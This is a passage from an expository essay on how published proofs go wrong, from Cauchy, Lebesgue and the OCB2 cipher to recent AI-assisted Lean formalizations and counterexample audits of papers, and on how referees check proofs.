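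Heavy use is therefore decent evidence that a lemma is true, at least in the situations where people have applied it. It is much weaker evidence that the published proof is right, because a true lemma with a broken proof never leads to a contradiction. The experts were right about crystalline cohomology, but Roby's mistake stayed in print for 59 years.

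## Assumptions hidden by wording or notation in Cauchy, Lebesgue and the OCB2 cipher

An argument can cover every case and quote every lemma correctly and still be wrong because it needs a condition that its words or symbols leave out. The hidden assumption is hard to notice because the sentence containing it looks complete. Two well-known examples, from Cauchy in 1821 and Lebesgue in 1905, depend on the order of the phrases "for every" and "there is". A third, from 2004, is in the security proof of OCB2, an encryption standard.

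### Cauchy's theorem on infinite sums

A function is continuous if small enough changes in x change its value as little as we like, so its graph has no jumps. Adding any finite number of continuous functions gives another continuous function. Augustin-Louis Cauchy extended this to infinite series in his 1821 textbook *Cours d'Analyse*. According to his theorem, if the terms of a series are continuous near a value of x where the series converges, the sum is continuous there too (quoted in translation in *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, 2017).

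A simple series seems to refute this. For x between 0 and 1, take

x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + ...

Every term is continuous, and the first n terms add up to xⁿ. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks to 0 if x is less than 1 but stays at 1 if x = 1, so the infinite sum jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

Whether this is a counterexample depends on what "converges" means. Let rₙ(x) be the remainder, the difference between the whole sum and the first n terms. Mathematicians now distinguish two conditions:

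- Pointwise convergence: for every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.
- Uniform convergence: for every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every x, |rₙ(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N.

In the first condition N can depend on x, but in the second the same N has to work for every x. Our series meets only the first. To bring xⁿ below 0.01 we need 7 terms at x = 0.5, 44 at x = 0.9, 459 at x = 0.99 and 4,603 at x = 0.999. No N is large enough for every x below 1, because the Nth root of ½ is below 1 and its Nth power is ½, which is greater than 0.01.

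In modern terms, Cauchy's proof moves x by a small amount h and splits the change in the sum into two parts. The change in the first n terms is small if h is small, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The change in the remainder is small if n is large. As with Kempe's two colour swaps, each step is valid on its own. But near x = 1 in our example, the first step requires h to be much smaller than 1/n, and the second requires h to be much larger than 1/n. Uniform convergence removes this conflict, because we can fix n first and choose h afterwards.

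Niels Henrik Abel published "exceptions" to the theorem in 1826. *A Burgessian critique of nominalistic tendencies in contemporary mathematics and its historiography* (2011) explains that Abel took Cauchy to require convergence only at ordinary numbers. Cauchy revised the theorem in 1853 to require that the sum of the terms from the nth up to any later one "always" (*toujours*) become infinitely small when n is infinitely large.

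Cauchy tried the new condition on a series closely related to Abel's, sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + ..., whose sum has a graph like the teeth of a saw. He set x = 1/n, so that x moves towards the jump as n grows. The remainder then approaches about 0.62 instead of 0, so the series does not satisfy the condition and is no exception to the revised theorem. Our series fails the condition too, because xⁿ approaches about 0.37 instead of 0 when x = 1 − 1/n.

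### The dispute over what Cauchy meant

On the traditional account, the 1821 theorem is false and Cauchy corrected it in 1853 by requiring uniform convergence. The historian Umberto Bottazzini blamed Cauchy's use of infinitesimals (nonzero numbers smaller in size than every ordinary positive number) for keeping Cauchy and Abel from distinguishing uniform from pointwise convergence.

Other scholars think the infinitesimals make the theorem correct. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson gave infinitesimals a rigorous foundation, now called nonstandard analysis, and used it to reread Cauchy. As *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) summarizes his view, the 1821 theorem is wrong as stated because it required convergence only at ordinary points, but the 1853 theorem is right if "always" includes points infinitely close to ordinary ones. Detlef Laugwitz went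 further, arguing that Cauchy's so-called errors are "correct theorems when interpreted with his own concepts". Craig Fraser objected that Laugwitz was reading Cauchy through a theory that Laugwitz had helped develop in the 1950s.

Bascelli and colleagues defend the infinitesimal reading in this dispute. They point out that Cauchy had already required convergence for every ordinary x, so "always" adds nothing unless x can take other values. They also find that his text lacks the "for every ... there is ..." pattern that defines uniform convergence today. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) similarly argues that the modern definition needs two variables where Cauchy used only x.

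This is decent evidence about 1853, though defenders of the traditional account could reply that Cauchy meant "for all x at once" and had no standard way to write it. The test at x = 1/n fits both readings, because mathematicians who never use infinitesimals also test for uniform convergence by letting x vary with n. The evidence about 1821 is weaker. *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011), which is sympathetic to infinitesimals, concedes that the original wording may be too ambiguous to reveal Cauchy's intention, "if Cauchy himself knew".

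A referee of Cauchy's 1821 text would not have needed to settle which condition he meant by "converges". The word could mean either of two conditions, the proof works under only one of them, and a reader as good as Abel took it to mean the other.

### Lebesgue's one-line step about projections

Henri Lebesgue (1905) made a mistake with the same two phrases in *Sur les fonctions représentables analytiquement*, a 78-page paper about functions we can write using addition, multiplication and limits. He needed a lemma about Borel sets, the sets we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking unions and intersections of sequences of sets. He had already shown that we need only nested intersections, in which each set contains the next.

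The projection of a set in the plane onto the x-axis consists of every x for which some point (x, y) is in the set. Lebesgue stated in a lemma that the projection of a Borel set is always a Borel set.

He proved it in a few lines. The projection of an interval (in the plane, a rectangle) is obviously an interval. Every Borel set comes from intervals by unions and nested intersections, and he wrote that these operations "se conservent en projection", meaning that projecting before or after them gives the same result.

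This is true for unions. Lebesgue saw part of the danger, since he warned in a footnote that it would be false for intersections in general. For example, the one-point sets {(0, 0)} and {(0, 1)} have the same projection but no points in common. He evidently thought the problem did not arise for nested sets.

It does not. Let Eₙ be the set of points (x, y) with y at least n. These sets are nested, and the projection of each one is the whole line. But no y is at least as large as every n, so the intersection of all the sets is empty, and so is its projection. The two results differ because they put the phrases in a different order:

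- x is in all the projections if, for every n, there is a y such that (x, y) is in Eₙ.
- x is in the projection of the intersection if there is a y such that, for every n, (x, y) is in Eₙ.

Only the first statement lets y change with n. The two statements are equivalent for nested sets that are closed (they include their boundaries) and bounded, because the values of y then have to accumulate around one that works for every n. Someone who pictures nested sets as shrinking discs with their edges included will therefore find Lebesgue's step obvious. Boundedness alone is not enough. For example, the sets of points with x between 0 and 1 and y greater than 0 but less than 1/n are bounded, but they also have an empty intersection, though each one's projection is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

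This example refutes the step but not the lemma, because the whole line and the empty set are both Borel sets. In 1916, Nikolai Luzin asked his student Mikhail Suslin in Moscow to study the paper. Suslin noticed the mistake and disproved the lemma by showing that some Borel sets have projections that are not Borel. This can happen even with an intersection of a sequence of open sets, and such intersections are among the simplest Borel sets after the open and closed ones.

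Suslin and Luzin later studied these projections, now called analytic sets. The textbook chapter *Borel and analytic sets* defines them differently, as the images of a certain standard space under continuous functions. Suslin proved that a set is Borel exactly when both it and its complement are analytic.

His result can also replace the lemma in Lebesgue's proof that a function defined implicitly by analytic expressions can be written explicitly. In the simplest case, the equations give exactly one y for every x. The values of x for which y lies in a given range form a projection of a Borel set, and so do the values for which y lies outside that range. Both sets are therefore analytic, and because they are complements, both are Borel, which is what Lebesgue needed.

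Descriptive set theory grew out of this and classifies sets of numbers by how complicated their definitions are. Kanovei and Lyubetskii credit Pavel Aleksandrov, along with Suslin and Luzin, for the first steps in 1916 and 1917 in *On some classical problems of descriptive set theory*. Kanamori (1995) follows the subject from Suslin to about 1937 in *The emergence of descriptive set theory*. By then Kurt Gödel had shown that the usual axioms cannot rule out fairly simple sets that lack the regular behaviour of analytic ones.

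### A condition of use in the OCB2 proof

OCB2 encrypts messages so that nobody without the key can read them or change them unnoticed. Rogaway introduced it, under the name OCB1 and with a proof that it was secure, in *Efficient Instantiations of Tweakable Blockciphers and Refinements to Modes OCB and PMAC* (2004). It became an international standard in 2009. In October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu reported in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that the proof was wrong and that an attacker could forge messages. They noted that people had widely believed OCB2 secure because of its proofs.

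OCB2 uses a block cipher, E, which scrambles a block of 128 bits with a secret key. A long message has many blocks, and the method needs what looks like a different cipher for each position. Rogaway obtained these from the single cipher E by combining the blocks with a secret mask, Δ. The mask depends on the position and on a nonce, a value that the sender uses for only one message. There are two versions, in which M is the block and ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying:

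- XE: E(M ⊕ Δ)
- XEX: E(M ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ

XE takes slightly less computation than XEX, but it is safe only if nobody runs it backwards. OCB2 uses XEX for every block except the last. It uses XE for the last block, which the recipient can recover without running the cipher backwards, and for a checksum that reveals tampering.

If the same input went through both versions with the same mask, the two outputs would differ by exactly Δ, which would reveal the mask. Rogaway knew this, so he made the theorem about the combined component, XEX*, conditional on using only one of the two versions for a given nonce and position.

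The slides of Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, set out the proof in three steps, which are roughly as follows:

1. Replace the block cipher with a random rearrangement of all possible blocks.
2. Show that nobody who obeys the condition can distinguish XEX* from a collection of independent random rearrangements.
3. Show that OCB2 would be secure if it used such a collection.

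The last two steps can be combined only if OCB2 always obeys the condition. It does obey it within a single message. When the sender encrypts three blocks, positions 1 and 2 use XEX and position 3 uses XE. Decryption follows the same pattern.

*Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) explains that the condition can fail across two messages. Suppose the sender encrypts a two-block message, and the recipient later tries to decrypt a one-block message with the same nonce. Position 1 uses XEX in the first message, where another block follows it, but XE in the second, where it is the last block. An honest sender never uses a nonce twice, but a forger can, and a proof that forgery is impossible must cover anything a forger might send.

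In the proof, this assumption sits inside an inequality. Leaving out the technical details, it says

P(forging in OCB2) ≤ A(B) + P(forging in the ideal version)

Here B is an imaginary attacker who runs OCB2 on the forger's behalf, and A(B) measures how well B can distinguish XEX* from the ideal collection. Rogaway had proved that A(B) is at most 9.5q²/2¹²⁸, where q is the number of times B uses XEX*. Even if q is a trillion, this bound is less than one in 30 trillion. But the bound applies only if B obeys the condition, and for some forgers no such B exists. Inoue and colleagues found a forgery that always succeeds. The part of the original claim about attackers who can only ask for encryptions still holds, because they never cause the conflict.

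Rogaway advertised "simpler proofs" in the abstract of his 2004 paper, and dividing a proof into parts does make each part easier to check. The proof about XEX* takes up about eight pages of the appendix, and the proof that applies it to OCB2, which contains the mistake, takes up about one. A referee with limited time would naturally spend most of it on the eight pages, which contain the harder mathematics.

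Kazumaro Aoki and Kan Yasuda published a further security analysis in 2013 that was supposed to cover OCB2, but it was also wrong about OCB2. Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the proofs for educational purposes, not looking for an attack, when they found what seemed to be a tiny gap. Because they believed in the method, they tried several times to repair the proof before they realized that they could forge messages. Less than three weeks later, other researchers had shown how to read encrypted messages as well.

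Using XEX for the last block as well repairs OCB2. This adds only one more ⊕ operation to each encryption or decryption, and with the change Inoue and colleagues could prove the security that Rogaway had claimed. The standards committee nevertheless told people to stop using the original version.

Bernstein lists several other faulty proofs in cryptography, along with a survey by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that covers many more. In 2024, for instance, two teams independently found an error in a 2007 proof for XCB, a method for encrypting disks.

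### Why the missing condition is hard to see

The wording or notation in these arguments does not show the missing condition. Cauchy's word "converges" contains no N, so nothing prompts a reader to ask whether N depends on x. Projecting a set removes y, so a reader who compares projections cannot see that y changes from one set to the next. In the formulas for XEX*, the choice between XE and XEX is one more label next to the nonce and the position. Different labels normally stand for independent ciphers, but these two share a mask, which the symbols do not show.

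The assumption also holds automatically in the cases a reader is most likely to try. If there are only finitely many values of x, the largest of their Ns works for all of them. If there are only finitely many nested sets, their intersection is just the last set, so it makes no difference whether we project before or after intersecting. And OCB2 meets its condition whenever we follow a single message from beginning to end. A reader who checks a small example will therefore become more confident in the argument, as with Kempe's method on the icosahedron.

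This kind of error is not sharply distinct from an omitted possibility, since we could also say that Rogaway left out the case of two messages with the same nonce and different lengths. But a reader looking for a missing case needs a list of cases to compare with the text, and none of these three arguments contains one. The reader can expose the error by writing the shorthand out in full and checking, wherever "there is" appears or is implied, what the thing is allowed to depend on. Lean requires authors to do this, because it rejects a proof that swaps the two phrases without justification, though a formal statement can still differ from the claim its author had in mind.

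## What machine audits found in published papers

People found most of the errors described so far one at a time, often while trying to use, teach or extend a result. AI models made it practical to check a large sample of papers by late 2025 and a whole area of mathematics in 2026. Some audits formalize papers in Lean, some search for counterexamples, and others have a model read each paper and list its mistakes. The most ambitious formalization covered the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is about 15,000 pages long.

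### A proof with about 100 authors

A group is a collection of transformations in which we can carry out any two in succession and undo any one. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Many groups contain a normal subgroup, which is a smaller group that we can factor out, much as we can divide 24 by 2. Repeating this breaks the cube's group into pieces with 2, 2, 2 and 3 elements. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the identity (the transformation that changes nothing), so we cannot break it down. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron form a simple group, although 60 is not a prime number.

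The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. As Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) states it, every one of them is of one of these types:

- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements
- an alternating group, which consists of the rearrangements of five or more symbols that we can make with an even number of swaps
- a group in one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", built over finite number systems
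- one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements

Much of the difficulty in classifying the finite simple groups lies in proving that the list is complete. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group outside the cyclic family has an even number of elements, so it must contain an involution, an element other than the identity that gives the identity when applied twice. Richard Brauer had already proposed identifying a simple group from the centralizers of its involutions. An element's centralizer is the set of elements that give the same result whether applied before or after it. About 100 mathematicians worked through the possibilities in more than 500 articles. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021) calls the classification the most famous modern effort to prove a theorem collaboratively.

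### The missing quasithin case

Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but nobody had finished the case of the quasithin groups. These are, roughly, the smallest of the simple groups that resemble groups of matrices over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Gorenstein believed Geoffrey Mason had dealt with them, but Mason's long manuscript was incomplete and he never published it. Самойлова (2026), in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*, dates the completion of the original proof to 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published 1,221 pages on the quasithin groups.

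*FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions another missing case, which involves a group closely related to the sporadic group M₂₂. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later repaired the gap.

Specialists knew about the quasithin case, unlike the possibility that Kempe left out, but they wrongly assumed that someone else's manuscript settled it. The gap is more like Roby's misquoted lemma, because in both cases the argument relied on a source that did not contain the proof.

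### The errors that Axiom found

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the whole classification. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. An earlier, human-led formalization of the Feit–Thompson theorem alone took six years, according to figures collected by Nie and colleagues. Lean's main library of mathematics had only 1.9 million lines in 2025.

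*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a project that follows the original proof and draws on 715 papers and books. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final checking, has checked every logical step, so nobody needs to read the 43.1 million lines. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises running some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code. At a minimum, someone has to confirm that the final theorem and its definitions mean what they should and that the code makes no extra assumptions.

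The classification stands. In the published arguments behind it, Axiom found a long list of errors, which fall into three levels of severity:

1. Most were minor: typographical errors, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses (conditions that a theorem needs but its statement leaves out).
2. Thirty-four were "noteworthy deviations from the published record" that the project had to resolve before it could finish.
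3. The most substantial of the 34 concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Axiom's mathematicians wrote a new proof.

Accounts of the second level differ. The project's entry in Bernstein's list credits Axiom with counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. Самойлова reports 34 substantial discrepancies, including claims with counterexamples, which suggests that not all 34 were false claims. Axiom's own word, "deviations", could also cover a bad argument for a true claim. The figure of 34 is therefore well supported, but it is safer not to treat all 34 as false statements.

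Thirty-four deviations in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. Even if each were in a different work, they would affect fewer than 5% of the 715 papers and books, whereas Bergman found a serious error in a third of the papers he reviewed. Part of the difference may be real, because group theorists relied on these papers for decades and had time to correct them. Axiom and Lamport also used different standards of seriousness.

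Another likely reason is that formalization can miss errors. The agents needed a valid proof of each statement they used, but not necessarily the published one. If an agent found its own proof of a true lemma, a mistake in the printed proof could have gone unrecorded. The agents also did not need to check claims in the same papers that the classification does not use. The count is therefore better read as a minimum.

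### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

For any finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. In *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, Cook (2026) calls G unbalanced if it has an involution t, with centralizer C(t), such that O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

The alternating group on seven cards is an example. Let t be the rearrangement that swaps cards 1 and 2 and also swaps cards 3 and 4. The rearrangements in the group that commute with t form the centralizer of t. Each of them keeps cards 5, 6 and 7 among themselves, because t leaves only those cards in place. The three rotations of those cards, including the one that changes nothing, form a normal subgroup of the centralizer, because relabelling the cards turns each rotation into one of the three. This subgroup has an odd number of elements. But the whole group is simple and has an even number, so its only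 normal subgroup of odd size is the identity, and the group is therefore unbalanced.

The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. Mathematicians use it in the larger proof to identify a simple group's family from the structure of a centralizer.

While formalizing a proof published in 1986, Axiom Math's engineers found counterexamples to an assertion that the proof relied on, so the proof was wrong as written. The theorem is still true, and Axiom Math reports that other proofs of it remain valid. The company's mathematicians also developed a replacement proof that draws on work by Solomon from 1976 and tracks how the simple pieces of different subgroups are related. They formalized the version of this proof that applies to simple groups.

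The error had been in print for 40 years. As with Roby's theorem, using the result could not have exposed the error, and few people had a reason to recheck this proof because others existed.

### A stability test in particle physics

Formalization has also exposed a false theorem in physics. A 2006 paper studied the two-Higgs-doublet model, which adds a second Higgs field to the standard theory of particles. The paper gave a condition that was supposed to guarantee that the model is stable, meaning that its potential energy cannot fall without limit as the fields grow. When Joseph Tooby-Smith translated the argument into Lean in 2026, he found parameter values that satisfy the condition but make the model unstable.

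The trouble is that a potential can pass a test in every direction separately and still be unstable. In a simplified example with field strengths a and b, let the energy be

V = b⁴ − ab

Along a straight line from zero with a fixed ratio m = b/a, the energy is V = m⁴a⁴ − ma². If m is positive, V has a lowest value of −1/(4m²) and eventually rises because the fourth power outgrows the square. If m is negative, or if a or b is zero along the whole line, V never drops below zero. So V has a lower limit along every straight line from zero.

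But the limit depends on the line. It is −25 for m = 0.1 and −2,500 for m = 0.01, and no single limit works for every line. If we hold b at 1 and let a grow, V = 1 − a falls without limit. This path is also a straight line, but the test doesn't cover it because the path doesn't pass through zero.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters here, as it did for Cauchy and Lebesgue. Each direction has its own lower limit, but no single limit works for all of them. The result rules out the claim that every setting that passes the test is stable, but it does not rule out the model.

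### When a failed translation is not an error in the paper

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released a much broader collection of formalized papers, most of them from arXiv. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that the model Gemini 4 turned about 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science into nearly 240,000 Lean files. The collection marks a key claim as refuted in 1,109 of the papers, or about 4%.

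The 4% of papers with mismatches do not necessarily contain errors, as the project warns. AI agents had reviewed the translations, but the project had not yet contacted the papers' authors. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* explains that Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the papers and whether the large theorems that the papers cite appear in the right form.

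A small difference in conventions can make a true claim false when it is translated into Lean. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A careless translation of (n − 1) + 1 = n then fails at n = 0, although the author's formula was correct. Lean would confirm this counterexample, but it would disprove only the translation.

Translating a proof into Lean can also hide an error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish between finding some Lean proof of a theorem and faithfully translating a paper's own proof. An AI can find a Lean proof by changing the argument until Lean accepts it, so success does not show that the written proof was correct. They also prove that faithfully resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a program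 ever stops), which no computer can solve. This result concerns the hardest possible texts and does not show how often translation fails on ordinary papers.

Nie and colleagues formalized large parts of the classification separately from Axiom. In a pilot with ten items from the literature, only six translations were correct without review. They note that when attempts to prove a statement fail, the cause may be a defect in the source, a bad translation or a missing dependency, and these can be hard to tell apart at first.

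Differences between a paper and its formal version are often harmless. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one AI agent to compare selected statements in the August 2026 Lean proof with the papers it was based on, and a second agent to challenge the first agent's reports. Some of the Lean results cover only the special curves that the proof needs, and others use different definitions. None of the differences he investigated established an error in the papers or the Lean code.

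### Counterexamples to main theorems

A model can try to show that a proof's conclusion is false instead of translating the proof. Gehrunger describes an audit that used this method in Proofs and Prompts. He and four colleagues carried it out for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. They had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

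| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The share of papers with errors depends greatly on what counts as an error. In the earlier group, 6% of papers had a major error, 36% had a major or minor one, and 64% had at least a literal gap in a main theorem. A theorem stated for every n that fails only at n = 0, where the author plainly meant positive n, would presumably be an edge case. These papers were preprints, and some may never have been refereed, so their errors are not necessarily ones that referees missed.

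The fall in major errors is based on few papers. The percentages correspond to 39 papers with major errors in the earlier group and 2 in the later one. If the true rate had not changed, 2 or fewer of these 41 papers would fall in the later group only about 2% of the time. The fall in findings of any kind, from 64% to 39%, involves far more papers and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Gehrunger's preferred explanation is that authors had begun running their own AI checks. In the table, major errors fell by about three quarters, minor ones by about half and edge cases by only a fifth, as we would expect if authors used these checks to fix the serious problems and left the trivial ones alone.

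His other suggestion, that models have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, can't easily explain the whole fall. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. If exactly a quarter did, the model missed every major error in those papers, and the rest had major errors as often as before, the overall rate would have dropped only to about 4.5%, or about six papers in 137. For this explanation to account for a drop to two papers, many more authors would have to have used AI without acknowledging it. They may well have done so, and the difference between six papers and two could also be luck. Models may therefore have this difficulty even if it is not the main cause of the fall.

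Comparing papers that acknowledge AI use with papers that don't would help only a little, since authors who use a model to write may also use one to check. An experimenter could get a clearer answer by planting the same kinds of error in human-written and machine-written theorems and seeing whether the model finds them equally often.

### Mistakes in AI conference papers

One audit did use planted errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the leading AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. All of these papers had passed peer review, unlike many in the MathArena audit.

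The checker reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps and inconsistent numbers. A second pass removes false alarms and marks mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result or its interpretation. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

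Mathematics or formulas accounted for 54.0% of the mistakes, the text for 31.4%, tables or figures for 9.3% and cross-references for 5.3%.

Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 errors that the checker reported in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They judged 86 of the confirmed errors to be substantive, and the checker judged 76 to be substantive, with 62 in common. They and the checker therefore disagreed about the seriousness of 38 confirmed errors, or about 14%.

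To measure what the checker missed, the researchers put 90 errors into copies of five of their own papers, six to a copy, and ran the checker three times on each copy. It missed 40.0% of the errors overall, including a third of the mathematical errors, 44% of the errors in the text, and 46% of those in cross-references.

These figures give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper are real, the checker found about 3.9 real ones. If those are 60% of the total, the total is about 6.5. The estimate is rough because planted errors may differ from the ones authors make. The 60 papers were also not typical, since Bianchi and colleagues chose only from papers in which the checker had reported a substantive mistake.

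The average number of mistakes the checker reported per paper rose from 3.8 for NeurIPS 2021 to 5.9 for NeurIPS 2025. The number also rose when the checker saw only the first ten pages, so longer appendices alone do not explain the rise. Tired reviewers may be part of the reason, since submissions to ICLR, another conference, grew from 1,013 for 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. Hurried authors would produce the same trend, and the data are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

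One of the flawed proofs concerned a way of summarizing a network of nodes. According to the proof, two networks with the same summary must have the same end nodes. But the summary pools the end nodes' values without recording which value came from which node, so matching summaries don't show that the end nodes match. Similarly, two classes can have the same set of exam marks but different students. A reader can spot this error without deciding whether the theorem is true.

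The checker also flagged a paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The paper was internally consistent and GPT-5 had no search tool, so the model must have learned the correct figure in training. Neither a formal proof nor a search for counterexamples would have revealed the error.

### Which errors an audit can reach

In 17 of the 28 papers in which Bergman found a serious error, he reported nothing wrong with the main results, so even a perfect search for counterexamples to those results would have missed the errors. But such a search could have found the false results of Roos and of Voevodsky and Kapranov. It could also have found the flaw in the security claim for OCB2, because a forged message is a counterexample to that claim.

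A search for counterexamples to the steps of a proof, as well as to its theorem, would catch many more errors. Kempe's double swap, Roby's misquoted formula, Lebesgue's lemma and the assertion in the 1986 proof all have counterexamples, although the theorems they supported are true. The search would still miss steps where the conclusion is true but the reason given for it is bad, because these have no counterexample and someone has to judge the reasoning itself.

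People can check counterexamples quickly. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. The AI reported a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five. Some were theorems that have counterexamples. Another was in a 2023 paper of his own, where a proof misdescribed certain functions, though the theorem still seems to hold. He says he can verify in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, but certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found none.

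A correct counterexample can also draw attention to a minor error while a more serious one goes unnoticed. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a counterexample to a lemma in a paper he had co-written, and suspected that the sender had used AI. The section's main theorem did not need the lemma. But earlier, the paper misdescribed a key definition on which all the later results depended, and neither the sender nor the referee had noticed. He believed he could fix the mistake. Formalizing the paper might not have exposed it either, because Lean will accept a valid proof about the wrong object.

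## What mathematicians check when they referee

The referee who missed the misdescribed definition in theHigherGeometer's paper may well have read other pages closely. Referees read some parts of a paper much more carefully than others. Researchers have studied these choices by interviewing editors and watching mathematicians judge short proofs.

### Where referees look

Greiffenhagen conducted 95 interviews and collected about 100 referee reports. His interviewees mostly discussed highly ranked journals, where they thought refereeing was more careful than elsewhere.

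Many of the mathematicians interviewed said they look for the outline of the argument rather than read line by line. They skip steps they could carry out themselves with standard techniques and spend their time on the rest. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper on a familiar problem at page 37, knowing that the difficulty had to be there. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper closely and then "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible".

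Referees also read more carefully when a result seems too strong, the methods seem too weak, or the author suddenly gives less detail. These are sensible warning signs, but Roby's misquoted formula had none of them. According to one editor, older referees often skip the author's proof of a lemma if they can see how to prove it themselves. This habit guards against false lemmas, but referees can miss a bad proof of a true one.

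The author's name also affects how closely referees check a paper. Referees usually know it, although the American Mathematical Society began hiding names at two of its journals in 2022. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees check established authors less strictly than new PhDs, but that they place less trust in experts who move into a new area and in authors known for making mistakes. Voevodsky thought such trust explained why errors survive. The editors mostly saw it as a way to save time, and one said that the process would break down if every paper got the scrutiny given to a beginner's.

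### How experts judge short proofs

In *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) asked eight research mathematicians, none of them number theorists, to think aloud while judging arguments in number theory. Weber presented four as students' attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, so is n. The other four were harder, and one of those was an invalid argument that Weber had written himself. Five of the eight mathematicians had time for only two of the harder arguments.

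The participants assessed 225 steps in total. They accepted 122 immediately, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, but worked out a proof for only 15 of them. For 33 they relied on an informal argument, for 19 on examples and for 10 on something else.

Some of the examples participants tried were weak evidence. One step claimed that 3ᵃ + 1 has exactly one factor of 2 whenever a is even, and a participant checked only 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, because every power of 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8. Another step added up the divisors of n in pairs, d and n/d, for each divisor d below √n. A participant tried n = 8, which works, but the proof was about numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, and 8 does not. Trying 9 would have given 10 instead of 13, because the formula leaves out the square root.

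In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave five of Weber's arguments and a new one to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University, and recorded their eye movements. The table shows how many in each group accepted each argument.

| Argument | Main weakness | Weber's mathematicians (of 8) | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians (of 12) | Students (of 18) |
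|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² and 3, odd and even cases | Bad algebra, circular | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| n² and 3, starting from n = 3m | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1 | Uses a false claim | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| n² and 3, by contradiction | Awkward wording | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| n² and 3, in five lines | Omits the reason for the main step | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Integral of 1/x as a limit | Leaves assumptions unstated | not used | 6 | 11 |

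The first three arguments contain clear mistakes. For example, the one about primes includes the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor, 3, does not. The mathematicians gave 60 verdicts on these three arguments, all rejections, while the students accepted them about half the time. So experts reliably catch a plain mistake in a few lines of elementary mathematics when asked to judge it, but we can infer little from this about how often they would catch one in a 50-page paper.

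The Loughborough mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three arguments, so two of the 12 picked at random would disagree about any one of them slightly more than half the time. They may have been disagreeing about what the student could assume rather than about the mathematics, in which case the split is weaker evidence against relying on one referee at a journal. All eight of Weber's participants saw which theorem would complete the five-line argument, but they hesitated because they did not know whether the student was allowed to use it.

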